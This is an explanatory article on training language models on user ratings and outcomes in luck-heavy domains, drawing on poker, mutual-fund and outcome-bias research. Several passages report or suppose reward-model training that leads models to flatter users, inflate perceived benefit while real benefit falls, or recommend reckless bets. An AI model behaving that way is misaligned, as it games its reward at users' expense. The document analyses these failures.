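# Training AI on user feedback in domains where luck dominates results

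## How does user feedback train a language model, and where does luck enter?

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to write by predicting text. Developers then train them again on judgements of their answers. At first, most of those judgements came from paid annotators who followed written guidelines. A growing share now comes from users, who press a thumbs-up or abandon the chat, and from outcomes, such as a forecast that comes true or a trade that loses money.

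Training on user feedback works well where good answers reliably get good results, as in programming, where a program either runs or doesn't. In investing, card games and much of medicine, good advice can fail and bad advice can succeed. Sound investment advice can lose money, and a patient who takes a useless remedy can still get well. In such *high-variance domains*, most of the variation in short-run results comes from luck, meaning the part of a result that the adviser could neither control nor foresee from the information available. A model trained on these results may learn to imitate lucky advice, and one trained on users' approval may learn to imitate advice that sounded good.

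### The training loop

The feedback loop starts with a prompt, which is the user's question and the conversation so far. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Because the draws are random, the same prompt can produce "buy" on one run and "hold" on the next. Training depends on this variety because it needs different answers to compare.

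A *satisfaction signal* is a user's rating, thumbs-up or other sign of approval. An *outcome signal* is what happened after the user followed the advice. Developers convert either signal into a *reward*, a number attached to the answer, which training tries to increase. The reward is a proxy for what the developers want, and it can be a poor one. In *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a forecast scored zero if it got the direction of the share price wrong. If the direction was right, the forecast scored higher the closer it came to the size of the move. For example, a forecast of +3% scored about 75 points out of 100 when the share rose 5%.

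In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that users of Meta's chatbot left a heart, the "Love" reaction, on about 0.1% of its messages. Because ratings were so scarce, the researchers trained a *reward model*, a second model that learns from human judgements to predict how highly people would rate an answer. It learned from a million past replies, some with a heart and most without, and could then estimate the chance of a heart for replies no user had seen.

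Where people choose between two answers instead of reacting to one, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a score s and sets

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B)))

If two answers have equal scores, people should be equally likely to prefer either one. If one answer leads by a point, people should prefer it about 73% of the time. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) used both designs for Meta's character chatbots: a comparison model trained on annotators' choices, and classifiers that predict whether a user will give a thumbs-up or keep chatting. Either design applies patterns in the ratings to millions of new answers, whether or not those patterns are related to quality.

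Training on outcomes often requires no reward model, because the reward can be determined once the outcome is known. The system in *FutureWorld* (2026) has a model predict live events, waits for the results, and then uses them to fill in the rewards and update the model.

Reinforcement learning closes the loop by making high-reward answers more likely. A raw reward is a poor guide, because some prompts are easier than others, so many algorithms work from the *advantage*: how much better an answer scored than the average expected for the same prompt. A positive advantage raises the probability of the words in that answer, and a negative one lowers it. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-R1*, who train a model to pick Chinese shares, sample eight answers to each prompt and compute

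advantage = (reward of this answer − mean reward of the eight) / standard deviation of the eight

Guo and colleagues instead train a separate network to estimate the expected reward, and subtract that.

The updated model then goes back to users, and the loop repeats. When Han and colleagues gave their predictor of heart reactions a weight of 0.3, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, heart reactions rose by 28% in a live test. In March 2026, the makers of Cursor, a coding tool, described a version of this loop that can produce a new model every five hours. According to the tutorial site Daily Dose of DS, its signals include whether the user kept a suggested edit or sent a dissatisfied follow-up message.

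### One stock tip, three signals

Suppose a user asks whether to buy shares in a small chipmaker. The model's answer recommends buying and predicts an 8% rise within two weeks. (Optimism would be typical. The base and frontier models that Guo and colleagues tested predicted gains in 69–76% of cases, and gains came in 51%.)

The user finds the answer convincing and presses thumbs-up within a minute, before the result is known. The rating measures how good the advice looked to someone whose expectations the advice had just shaped.

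Two weeks later, the shares have fallen 6%, and the user returns and presses thumbs-down. A rating given after the result draws on more information, but it mixes the user's judgment of the advice with their feelings about the money. It is also open to *outcome bias*, the habit of giving a result more weight in judging a decision than it deserves as evidence of the decision's quality.

The result itself is the −6% return, or −7% relative to the market if the market rose 1%. It doesn't measure anyone's opinion or the reasoning behind the decision, so a careful analysis and a coin toss that both led to "buy" earn the same −6%.

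If the chipmaker instead wins a surprise contract in the second week and its shares rise 9%, the result reverses and the later rating probably changes too. The advice and the first thumbs-up stay the same.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) formalizes the difference between early and late approval. Early approval follows the foresight value, the benefit users expect after talking to the model. The model's answers influence that expectation, so training rewards answers that inflate it. Late approval follows the hindsight value, which is based on a real or simulated outcome. In the paper's simulated shop, where a language model played the customers, training on early approval raised satisfaction, but the customers' actual benefit fell below zero. Training on approval given after a simulated outcome raised both.

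Luck played little part in that shop, though. A television either had the 8K screen the customer wanted or it didn't, so the customer could recognize a false claim in hindsight. People who buy shares can also recognize false claims in hindsight, but their feedback then reflects luck as well.

### Noise and bias

A result like the chipmaker's has two parts:

r = q + e

Here r is the recorded result, q is the value of the advice (what it would earn on average over all the ways the two weeks could have gone) and e is luck. Sun and colleagues write a market return the same way, as a true value plus a random term that follows a bell curve centred on zero. If the tip is worth 0.5% and luck has a standard deviation of 6% (invented but plausible numbers), the tip loses money in about 47 of every 100 two-week periods, compared with 50 for a worthless tip.

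One loss is therefore very weak evidence that the tip was bad. If the answer had stated a probability, there would be a little more evidence, at least over many answers. *Calibration* means that stated probabilities match frequencies, so that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. A *proper scoring rule* scores stated probabilities so that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. One such rule is the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Someone who believes that a rise has a 60% chance expects a penalty of 0.24 for saying 60% and 0.33 for saying 90%. *Future-as-Label* (2026) reports that rewarding a model after real events resolved improved both its calibration and its accuracy.

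Luck that averages to zero is *noise*. Its typical size in the average of N independent results shrinks in proportion to the square root of N, so with enough data the average approaches q. *Bias* is error with a nonzero mean, b. The average result then settles on q + b, and more data only makes the developers surer of the wrong number. Bias does most harm when it differs between answers. If a rising market adds 2% to every share the model might pick, the algorithm removes that 2% when it subtracts the mean. But if users give confident tips an extra star regardless of their quality, subtracting the mean doesn't remove the advantage, and training rewards confidence.

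Thumbs-up data suffer from bias as well as noise, and collecting more of the same data would not remove the bias. Nie and colleagues judged their thumbs-up predictor unsuitable as a direct reward for reinforcement learning because of its biases. Users often skip the thumbs-up on a clarifying question and give it to the concrete answer that follows, so the predictor favoured wordy answers over asking. Users also tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when they are saying thank you and good night, so the predictor favoured flattery, the fault for which OpenAI withdrew an update of its GPT-4o model in April 2025.

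Stock returns look like the opposite case, very noisy but unbiased. They may not stay unbiased once training begins. Sun and colleagues assume in their equation that the luck term, e, averages zero, and averaging only helps if the results carry separate draws of luck. If a thousand users follow the chipmaker tip in the same fortnight, their results all depend on whether the same contract comes through, so they share one draw. Their average is q plus that single e, and a training algorithm can't distinguish a lucky e from a better q, so the noise becomes bias. Whether luck only slows training or sends it in the wrong direction depends on how often this happens and what prevents it.

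### Kind and wicked environments

Psychologists have found the same problem in human learners. Robin Hogarth, who studied how people form intuitions, called a learning environment *kind* when feedback is plentiful, accurate and links outcomes to the judgements that led to them, and *wicked* when feedback is poor, misleading or missing. His best-known example, taken from the medical writer Lewis Thomas, is an early twentieth-century New York physician known for detecting typhoid in its earliest stages. The physician felt patients' tongues and predicted typhoid, and he was invariably right because his unwashed hands spread the disease from one patient to the next.

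*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) sharpened the definition by comparing the cases people learn from with the cases they later have to judge. If the two match apart from random error, the environment is kind, even if the error makes prediction very inaccurate. The environment is wicked if the mismatch is systematic, which happens when some cases are never recorded, the population changes unnoticed, or the learner's own actions alter the results. For example, investors who study only the funds that survived are learning from a filtered record, and so is a model whose unlucky users have stopped sending feedback. Hogarth and colleagues warn that larger samples might not help when systematic and random mismatches combine.

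An environment can be wicked without being noisy. The typhoid physician faced no noise, since every forecast came true. Poker is a kind environment even though it is very noisy.

### From chess to the common cold

Statisticians can measure the role of luck in games. *The fair reward problem* (Sornette, Wheatley and Cauwels, 2019) describes how the investment writer Michael Mauboussin ranked activities from pure skill to pure luck by comparing the actual spread of results with the spread that chance alone would produce. If every game in an 82-game season were a coin toss, about two-thirds of teams would win between 44.5% and 55.5% of their games. The more the actual spread exceeds this, the more skill matters.

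Gilbert and Wells (2018), in *Ludometrics*, work from single matches instead. They estimate how much players differ in skill and how much each player's performance fluctuates from game to game, then compute

luck's share = variance of fluctuation / (variance of fluctuation + variance of skill)

In the notation above, this share is the variance of e divided by the sum of the variances of q and e. It is about 0.90 for major league baseball, 0.64 for chess and 0.59 for Go.

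Luck's share in chess is as high as 0.64 here because the games came from the world's top players, who are so close in skill that small fluctuations settle many of their games. Luck would decide almost nothing between a grandmaster and a beginner. Its share therefore depends on both the game and who is playing. This complicates training, because the answers being compared often come from one model and may differ little in quality. If so, luck's share is likely to be higher among those answers than among human advisers at large.

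Outside games, there are no league results to show how much luck affects the outcome of advice, so placing a domain on the scale from skill to luck takes judgement. Chess, across players of all levels, sits at the skill end. Sepsis, the life-threatening reaction to an infection, probably comes next, because prompt treatment considerably improves the odds of survival, though some patients die despite correct care. Clinicians can also learn to recognise the signs. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, describe nurses in neonatal intensive care who could detect dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive.

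Poker falls somewhere in the middle between skill and luck. One hand reveals little about the player, but Kahneman and Klein count the game as a "high-validity" situation, meaning one with reliable cues to learn from, because players do get better at recognising favourable bets. They are much more doubtful about stock picking, which belongs near the luck end, because a share's price would already reflect any public information that could predict its performance. Sornette and colleagues argue that rewarding outcomes is adequate where skill dominates but encourages gambling where luck does, especially if someone else absorbs the losses.

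Treating a cold also belongs at the far end, for a different reason. Nearly everyone recovers within a week or two, and the advice makes little difference. A physician can predict the recovery, so strictly speaking it isn't luck. But a training system that records only "patient recovered" cannot separate this predictable recovery from q, and will credit whatever remedy the answer recommended unless it also has data on how patients fared on different advice.

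## How many results does it take to tell good advice from lucky advice?

Proving that an adviser is good can take a very large sample, because the effect of luck on the average result shrinks only with the square root of the number of results. Suppose an adviser has a true edge of d per trial, such as 2% a year more than the market, and luck has a standard deviation of s per trial. After n independent trials, the adviser's average result will typically miss d by s/√n, which statisticians call the *standard error*. The economist John Cochrane applies the same rule to investment funds in teaching notes, explaining that if returns vary by σ from one period to the next, luck alone spreads the average returns of equally good funds by σ/√T after T periods.

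An analyst who wants the edge to stand z standard errors above zero sets d equal to z × s/√n and solves for n:

n = (z × s / d)²

The customary z is 1.96 because an adviser with no edge would average a result at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, in either direction, only 5% of the time. The number of trials needed grows with the square of the ratio of luck to edge, so an adviser with half the edge needs four times as many.

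### Poker, shares and patients

Poker players count their winnings in big blinds, the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand. Assume that a good player wins an average of 5 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard deviation of 90. The formula gives (1.96 × 90 / 5)², or about 1,245 blocks of 100 hands, for a total of 124,500 hands. A player who averages 2.5 big blinds per 100 hands would need almost 500,000 hands.

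If a fund manager beats the market by 2% a year on average, and the fund's *tracking error* (the standard deviation of the yearly gap between its return and the market's) is 10%, then n is (1.96 × 10 / 2)², or about 96 years.

Fund data support a tracking error of about that size. *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns* (Fama and French, 2010) reports an average standard error of 3.4% a year for funds with an average record of 112 months, which implies a tracking error of roughly 10%. *Reassessing False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance* (Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou, 2019) uses 2.1% a month, or about 7.3% a year. The 2% edge looks high, though. *Dissecting The Active Share Myth* (Swedroe) cites Petajisto's finding that the most active stock pickers beat their benchmarks by 1.26% a year after costs. Proving a 1.26% edge would take about 130 years with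 a tracking error of 7.3% and about 240 years with one of 10%.

With samples of this size, a good adviser still has only a 50% chance of passing the test. If the true edge is exactly 1.96 standard errors above zero, the measured edge will fall below that half the time. To give the adviser an 80% chance (80% *power*), the analyst raises z to 2.80, which roughly doubles the required sample to 254,000 hands or 196 years.

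In medicine, most patients may recover whatever advice they get, so the analyst has to compare two groups, and luck affects both. Assume that 90% of patients recover on the better advice and 85% on the worse. A yes-or-no result with probability p has a variance of p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for the first group and 0.1275 for the second. Their sum is 0.2175, so s is 0.466, and with d at 0.05 and z at 2.80 the formula gives about 680 patients per group. If the recovery rates were 99% and 98%, which is closer to what happens with a cold, the analyst would need about 2,300 per group.

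Halving the spread of results (s) reduces the number of results needed as much as doubling the average difference between good and bad advice (d). This is why some training methods try to subtract the effect of luck from each result before using it.

### Turning results into preference labels

A developer can turn results into training data by comparing two answers and labelling the one that did better as preferred. Suppose the two advisers behind them differ by a tenth of a standard deviation. The gap between one result from each has a mean of 0.1s, but its standard deviation is √2 × s because both results contain luck. The worse adviser therefore comes out ahead with probability

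Φ(−0.1 / √2) ≈ 0.47

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. About 47% of the labels will be wrong, and a coin toss would get 50% wrong. A tenth of a standard deviation isn't an unusually small difference, either. The chipmaker tip, worth 0.5% with luck of 6%, would lose to a worthless tip on an equally volatile share about 48% of the time.

Given unlimited labels of this kind, a Bradley–Terry reward model would still rank the two advisers correctly, but their scores would differ by only 0.11 points. With limited labels, it might rank them wrongly. It takes about 1,200 comparisons for the better adviser's share of wins to be 1.96 standard errors above one half. Averaging the size of each win or loss would take about 770 if luck follows a bell curve, because it uses the margins, which the labels leave out.

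Medical results differ because most comparisons end in a tie. If the developer compares one patient on each piece of advice, with the recovery rates of 90% and 85%, both patients recover or both fail to in 78% of pairs, so there is no winner to label. In the remaining pairs, the worse advice wins 39% of the time.

### The best of a thousand coin flippers

The calculations so far assume that someone chose the adviser before looking at the record, but people often look at the records first and then choose. If 1,024 advisers each predict ten market moves by flipping a coin, each has a 1 in 1,024 (1 in 2^10) chance of being right all ten times. On average, one of them will be, and the chance that at least one will is about 63%. A perfect record is therefore almost no evidence of skill in the best of 1,024 advisers, though it would be impressive in an adviser picked in advance. Even so, people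 in experiments have paid for the next prediction after a streak of correct calls on coin flips.

A simple correction is to divide the 5% allowance for false alarms by the number of advisers. With 1,024 advisers, z rises from 1.96 to about 4.06 and the required sample grows more than fourfold, so the fund manager with a 2% edge would need about 410 years instead of 96. Without a correction, a lucky fund can look highly skilled. If 1,024 funds have no edge, their luck is independent and each has a tracking error of 10%, the best would be expected to beat the market by more than 30% in a single year.

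Developers run the same risk when they generate many answers, or test many versions of a model, and keep whichever earned the most. The more candidates they try, the luckier the winner is likely to be.

### Luck and skill among mutual funds

Mutual funds offer a large test of this reasoning. Fama and French studied 3,156 US funds that actively picked shares between 1984 and 2006. For each fund, they estimated *alpha*, its average return beyond that of a passive portfolio with similar risks. They then subtracted each fund's alpha from its monthly returns to create an artificial record of a manager with just enough skill to cover costs. From these records, they drew 273 months at random, with repeats allowed. They repeated this 10,000 times to see how widely results would vary by luck alone.

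About 30% of the real funds had a positive alpha after costs, but Fama and French conclude that most of them were just lucky. They ranked funds by how many standard errors alpha was above zero. Funds around the 90th percentile had beaten their benchmarks by more than 3.3% a year for as long as they were in the sample, yet the artificial fund at that rank did better in about 90% of the simulations. The real funds matched the artificial ones only in about the top 3%, and no one could tell the good managers in that group from the lucky bad ones by their records.

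Funds showed more sign of skill before costs. Fama and French estimate that true alpha has a standard deviation of about 1.25% a year, compared with a standard error of 3.4% for a typical fund's measured alpha. Luck's share of the variance in measured alpha is therefore 3.4² / (3.4² + 1.25²), or 88%. Swedroe's *Sorting Luck From Skill* cites a similar figure of about 92% from the finance researcher Bradford Cornell. If luck's share is 88% and a fund appears to beat its benchmark by 5% a year before costs, the best guess is that its true edge is about 0.6% a year.

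Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, planted skilled funds in simulated data and found that the Fama–French test had little or no power to detect them. The problem was that Fama and French included funds with as few as eight months of returns, and a random draw of months could leave such a fund with even less data than it really had. These tiny samples produced extreme scores, which raised the score a real fund needed to count as skilled. An earlier test by Kosowski and colleagues, which had found many skilled managers, often classed unskilled managers as skilled. After correcting the short-history problem, Harvey and Liu place the evidence somewhere between the two tests' results.

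Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou found a similar weakness in another popular method, which had classed 75% of funds as having an alpha of zero. They simulated funds with known alphas and records as long as real ones, and the method wrongly put 65% of the funds with an alpha of plus or minus 2% in the zero group. Adding months of data helped, though adding funds didn't, and for alphas of 1% even two hundred years of data might not be enough. According to the Robert H. Smith School of Business, the researchers who had applied the method to mutual funds replied with their own simulations, in which it did much better, but they too advised care with small samples.

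Using newer data, from 1999 to 2023, Oh and Patton (2026) also find significant variation in skill among US funds in *Skill and Efficiency in the U.S. Mutual Fund Industry*. They improve predictions of future returns by splitting past alpha into two components. So some managers are probably skilled, but researchers disagree about how many, and a single manager's record is still weak evidence that he or she is one of them.

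### A 34.5% return in 2026

The same arithmetic applies to claims about AI traders. *Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a trading system tested in a practice account with no real money. Between March 11 and August 28, 2026, the account returned 34.5%, while a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies returned 14.4%.

The account was much riskier than the index fund. It fell as much as 26.8% from its peak, compared with 6.3% for the fund. Its Sharpe ratio, which is average return divided by volatility, was 1.46, compared with 2.10 for the fund. Those ratios and returns imply a volatility of about 53% a year for the account and 14% for the fund. An investor who had borrowed to buy enough of the index fund to match the account's volatility would have made more than 50% before borrowing costs.

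A volatility of 53% a year is equivalent to a standard deviation of about 36 percentage points over five and a half months. The standard deviation of the gap between the account and the fund is 27 to 38 points, depending on how closely the two moved together. The 20-point lead is therefore half to three-quarters of a standard deviation. An account with no edge and the same volatility would do at least as well roughly one time in four. If the lead were real and continued to grow at the same pace, it would take three to six years to reach 1.96 standard errors.

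The record is even weaker evidence about AI, because no language model drove the trades. The full system uses one language model to read company news and another to assess the economy, then applies fixed rules to turn their reports into a portfolio of ten shares whose prices have recently risen strongly. During the recorded months, simpler rules stood in for both models. Jia and colleagues later replayed the period with the models switched on. One configuration returned 0.8 points less than the rules alone and another returned 2.3 points more, but the margin of error around each difference included zero. Keeping a constant 5% in cash, without any model, added 2.6 points.

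They also checked how often the news model's verdict on a share matched the direction of the share's next price move. The two matched 49.4% of the time, while always guessing "up" would have been right 51–52% of the time.

Selection weakens the claim further, because many groups are building such systems. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) counts 80 AI trading systems that researchers had tested on real or simulated markets by the end of September 2026. If all 80 were worthless and as volatile as this account, we would expect luck to give about 20 of them as large a lead over a period of the same length. Weak testing could add more false winners. Only 47 of the 80 studies state what they assumed about trading costs, and only 48 report guarding against survivorship bias, the error of testing a strategy only on companies that are still around.

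### What millions of users can and cannot repair

A company with millions of users can collect some of these samples quickly. If 1,245 people each play 100 hands of poker on a model's advice, they produce the 124,500 hands in an evening, provided they don't play one another. Luck also affects patients with unrelated illnesses independently, so 680 per group is a modest number for a widely used chatbot, but the comparison is fair only if the two groups are equally ill at the start.

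Investors are different because their luck overlaps. Users who buy the same share in the same month share one draw of luck, like the followers of the chipmaker tip, and even users who hold different shares depend on the same market and often on the same industries. When the luck of any two users has a correlation of ρ, the results of N users are worth

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent results. As N grows, this figure approaches 1/ρ and stops. With a correlation of 0.05, a million users are worth 20 independent results, and ten million are worth 20 as well.

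The news model in Jia and colleagues' system was 49.4% accurate over 14,371 predictions. If the predictions had been independent, the margin of error would have been about 0.8 percentage points. Jia and colleagues allowed for overlap between predictions made on the same and neighbouring days and got a margin of 2 points, so the 14,371 predictions gave only as much information about accuracy as about 2,400 independent ones. If all the overlap was between predictions made on the same day, an average correlation of only about 0.04 between them would explain the wider margin.

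Ignoring the correlation between funds' returns produces false discoveries. Fama and French preserved this correlation by drawing the same months for every fund in each simulation, while Kosowski and colleagues resampled each fund separately. Harvey and Liu tried both methods on simulated funds with complete histories and no skill, using a test meant to raise a false alarm 10% of the time. Separate resampling raised false alarms in 14–28% of cases, depending on which part of the ranking they tested, while drawing the same months for all funds kept the rate near 9%. In Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou's simulations, realistic correlation between funds made estimates of how many were skilled about five times as variable.

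With data on thousands of funds, Fama and French could place the standard deviation of true skill between 0.75% and 1.75% a year, but they couldn't tell which managers had the skill. Similarly, a developer might learn from pooled results that some kinds of investment advice are better than others without having enough evidence to reward any particular answer.

To learn more than that, the developer needs results from more months, with different news and different markets. Suppose a model's advice beats the market by 2% a year on average, each user's tracking error is 10%, and any two users' luck has a correlation of 0.05. With a million users, the developer would need about five years of results instead of the 96 needed with one user, if luck were independent from year to year. Cursor's five-hour training cycle would help little here because five hours of trading add almost nothing to the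 market history, however many people rate the advice.

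## Once the result is known, do people rate the advice or the result?

User ratings could reduce the number of cases a developer needs to evaluate advice. Evaluating it from results alone may take hundreds or thousands of cases, but a user who has read the advice can, in principle, judge it from one. This works only if the user rates the advice rather than the result. Since the 1980s, psychologists have found that people rate the same decision differently once they know how it turned out.

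### Surgeons and gamblers

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, described medical decisions to 20 students and asked them to rate the thinking behind each one, from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from the operation. The students rated his physician's decision to operate 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across seven pairs of identical decisions, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher when the outcome was a success.

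The students had all the information the physician had, so they could learn nothing from the death about the quality of the decision. Baron and Hershey questioned eight of the students afterwards, and seven said that results shouldn't count. Those seven showed the bias anyway, and so did all four who believed they had ignored the results.

Readers of a medical case might still suspect that the physician knew something they didn't, so Baron and Hershey also used gambles settled by a fair roulette wheel, with ratings from −30 to 30. A man who turned down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300 scored 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. If he took the $200, the result of the gamble still affected his score, which was 15.1 when the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when it would have won. An adviser who recommends the safe option can therefore be rated lower if the gamble would have won.

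In another of their experiments, the bias led people to trust the worse decision-maker. Students imagined a classmate drawing cards for both of them, with $20 each for a red card. One deck was half red and the other had an unknown mix. The classmate drew from the unknown deck, put the card back and switched to the half-red deck for a second draw. Switching makes more sense after a black card, which suggests that the unknown deck is short of reds, than after a red one. But after reading that the classmate won both times, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate choose for them and one became less willing. After reading about two losses, three became more willing and 12 less.

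Baron and Hershey's main medical experiment had only 20 students, so they could measure the effect only roughly. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people online. They measured the effect with Cohen's d, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. It was 1.10 when the physician made the decision and 0.77 when the patient did, compared with 0.53 and 0.21 in the original. The design may explain part of the increase. The students in 1988 read both endings and could repeat their first rating from memory, while each person in the replication read only one ending, just as chatbot users see only one.

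People in the replication were also much less inclined to think that results shouldn't count. When asked whether they should take the outcome into account, their average answers were above 4 on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes). Only 44 people answered 1 or 2, and even they rated the decision higher after a success (d = 0.64). Many users who rate advice by its result may therefore see nothing wrong with doing so.

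### Paying for luck

Neither study had people rate the decision without learning the result, so neither could separate the benefit of good luck from the harm of bad luck. An experiment at Tilburg University made that comparison with real money. The researchers put 134 students into pairs for five rounds. In each round, one student, the agent, divided the other student's 100 points between a safe asset and a risky one. The safe asset kept its value. The risky asset had a one-third chance of gaining 250% and otherwise lost everything, for an average gain of 16.7%. The other student, the principal, then decided how much of a separate 100 points to give the agent as a reward.

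In 34 pairs, the principal paid after seeing the investment but before learning the result, while in the other 33, the principal paid after seeing both. Every principal knew the odds and knew that the agent could not influence the draw, so the result gave them no reason to change their opinion of the agent.

| Average reward, in points | Risky asset gained | Risky asset lost |
|---|---|---|
| Principal paid before the result | 18.72 | 18.94 |
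| Principal paid after the result | 28.78 | 10.54 |

When principals knew the result, lucky agents earned almost three times as much as unlucky ones. After a success, each additional point invested in the risky asset raised the reward by 0.46 points on average, but after a failure, agents who had lost a lot earned about as much as agents who had lost a little.

This asymmetry gives the agent a reason to take risks. Success comes one time in three, so each additional point at risk adds about 0.15 points to the agent's expected reward. An agent who invests 80 points instead of 20 can expect about 9 more points per round, compared with a typical reward of around 19. The agent would have this incentive even if the risk were bad for the principal. If a success paid 150% instead of 250%, the risky asset would lose 16.7% on average, yet the agent would still gain by investing more, provided principals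 kept paying in the same way. A model trained to maximize such rewards would learn to recommend large bets because it would share in the gains but not the losses.

Another possible explanation is that principals who had just won wanted to share their good fortune, without thinking any better of the agent's decision. The researchers tested this with 297 people online, who imagined an adviser investing $10,000 for them in the same two assets. They rated their satisfaction with the decision and, separately, with the result. Before any result, the average rating of the decision on a seven-point scale was 4.39 if the adviser put $1,500 at risk and 2.39 if the adviser put $8,500 at risk. A win raised ratings of both decisions considerably, including the riskier one that people had disliked. A loss lowered them by less, and its effect on the cautious decision was too small to distinguish from chance.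 A wish to share winnings can't explain these changes, because participants had no reward to give.

In a third experiment, at Heidelberg University, clients told their agents which of five investment strategies they wanted, from "very conservative" to "aggressive growth". They later saw their request, the agent's investment and the result, and sent the agent a message ranging from "very dissatisfied" to "very satisfied". On a scale with zero as neutral, agents who ignored the request and got lucky averaged 1.1, while agents who followed it and were unlucky averaged 0.6. After a win, whether the agent had followed the request made no significant difference to the rating. It did make a difference after a loss, but even then agents who had ignored the request averaged −0.2, close to neutral.

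### Mistaking risk for skill

Investors show the same habit when they choose funds. Heuer, Merkle and Weber (2017), in *Fooled by Randomness*, surveyed experienced private investors about simulated groups of funds and found that they confused risk-taking with skill. The investors paid too little attention to a fund's volatility and to how many other funds were competing for the top place. If a thousand funds have no edge, doubling their volatility doubles the expected lead of the luckiest one, and investors who ignore volatility will mistake the larger lead for greater skill.

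People can see skill even where they have every reason to know there is none. In *Would you pay for transparently useless advice?* (Powdthavee and Riyanto, 2014), 378 students in Thailand and Singapore bet on five coin flips. The students supplied the coins and took turns flipping them. Each received five predictions in sealed envelopes, and could pay 10 tokens to open the next one before betting or open it for free afterwards. The researchers split the predictions between heads and tails so that about half the students would see a correct first prediction, a quarter would see two correct predictions in a row, and so on.

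Among students who hadn't bought the first prediction, about 9% bought the second if the first had been right. After four correct predictions, 43% bought the fifth. Among those who had seen both right and wrong predictions, no more than about 4% bought in any round. The 43% is imprecise because at most 23 students had seen four correct predictions, but the share who bought rose steadily with each correct prediction. Most buyers then followed the prediction when they bet. Students who did well on a test of probability were no less susceptible.

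A chatbot with a large audience would give some users a streak of successful tips by chance. If a million people each took four tips that had a 50% chance of coming true, and their luck was independent, about 62,500 would see all four come true. These users would have the most reason to return and give good ratings, while many disappointed users would have stopped using the product.

### How much weight does a result deserve?

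Judging a decision by its result is sometimes reasonable. Baron and Hershey note that people usually know less than the decision-maker did, so a bad result can be a sign of a bad decision. If a space shuttle explodes, for example, it makes sense to investigate how the decision to launch was made. *Judgment by outcomes* (Hershey and Baron, 1992) examines when such judgements are justified.

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much weight a result should get:

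odds after the result = odds before × P(result if the advice was good) / P(result if the advice was bad)

The last fraction, the *likelihood ratio*, measures how much more likely the result is under one explanation than under the other. Suppose one surgeon in ten is careless, and careless surgeons lose 10% of patients in a routine operation while careful ones lose 2%. A death is five times as likely with a careless surgeon, so it should raise the probability that this surgeon is careless from 10% to about 36%. A survival should lower it only to about 9%, because most patients survive with either kind of surgeon.

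The chipmaker tip is different because a good tip loses money almost as often (46.7% of the time) as a worthless one (50%). A user who initially thinks the tip is equally likely to be good or worthless should therefore put the chance that it was good at 48% after a loss and 52% after a gain. Using the exact return helps a little. A 6% fall lowers the chance to about 48%, and a 9% rise increases it to about 53%. Switching from thumbs-up to thumbs-down on this evidence is a large overreaction. The user would typically need around 850 independent tips of this kind to move from 50% to 95%.

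If the rater can see everything that matters about a decision, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the result should get no weight. This was true in Tilburg, where an investment of 50 points had the same odds whoever made it. Users of language models usually see only part of what matters. They can read the answer, but they can't tell whether the model overlooked an important fact, and many lack the knowledge to assess a medical or financial argument. It is therefore reasonable for them to give the result some weight. But if the developer also records the result as an outcome signal, using ratings influenced by that result counts the same evidence twice.

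Another group of researchers tested whether people draw the right inference when they can't see the decision. Participants, mostly students, first chose between a safer and a riskier lottery with the same average payout. The safer one had 90% of its payouts in the middle and 5% at each extreme, compared with 40% and 30% for the riskier one. An adviser who knew the client's preference then chose between two similar lotteries for the client, who saw only the payout before rating the adviser from 1 to 7.

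With these odds, an extreme payout is six times as likely to come from the riskier lottery. A client who initially thinks both lotteries equally likely should therefore raise the probability of the riskier one to 86% after an extreme payout. Clients who wanted safety should have given their best ratings after middling payouts, but they rated advisers almost exactly as the risk-lovers did. Among clients of both types who saw only their own payouts, ratings averaged 2.47 after low payouts, 4.58 after middling ones and 5.72 after high ones. Bayes' rule can justify considering the payout, but it can't justify safety-seekers giving their highest ratings after high payouts, which suggested that the adviser had gone against their wishes.

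### Can explanation or accountability reduce the bias?

Explanation can help if it addresses the particular mistake. In *When Transparency Fails*, Powdthavee, Riyanto and Zhang (2024) repeated the coin-flip experiment with 750 students and showed some of them a diagram of how the researchers had split the predictions, making clear that some students would see a winning streak whatever happened. Students who saw the diagram were significantly less willing to pay for a prediction after a streak. The diagram helped much less when the price of a prediction went to charity. Powdthavee and colleagues suggest that some students treated the donation as a way to keep their luck going, even though they knew the predictions were random.

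People also judge a decision more fairly when they have no doubt about its quality. *Can advisors eliminate the outcome bias in judgements and outcome-based emotions?* (Bachmann, 2018) compared participants who invested with and without an adviser who removed any uncertainty about which choice was best. The advice could eliminate outcome bias in how participants judged the decision, especially after losses. But advised participants reacted more emotionally to losses than unadvised ones, and were less willing to make the same choice again. So even users who accept that the advice was good may press thumbs-down after a loss.

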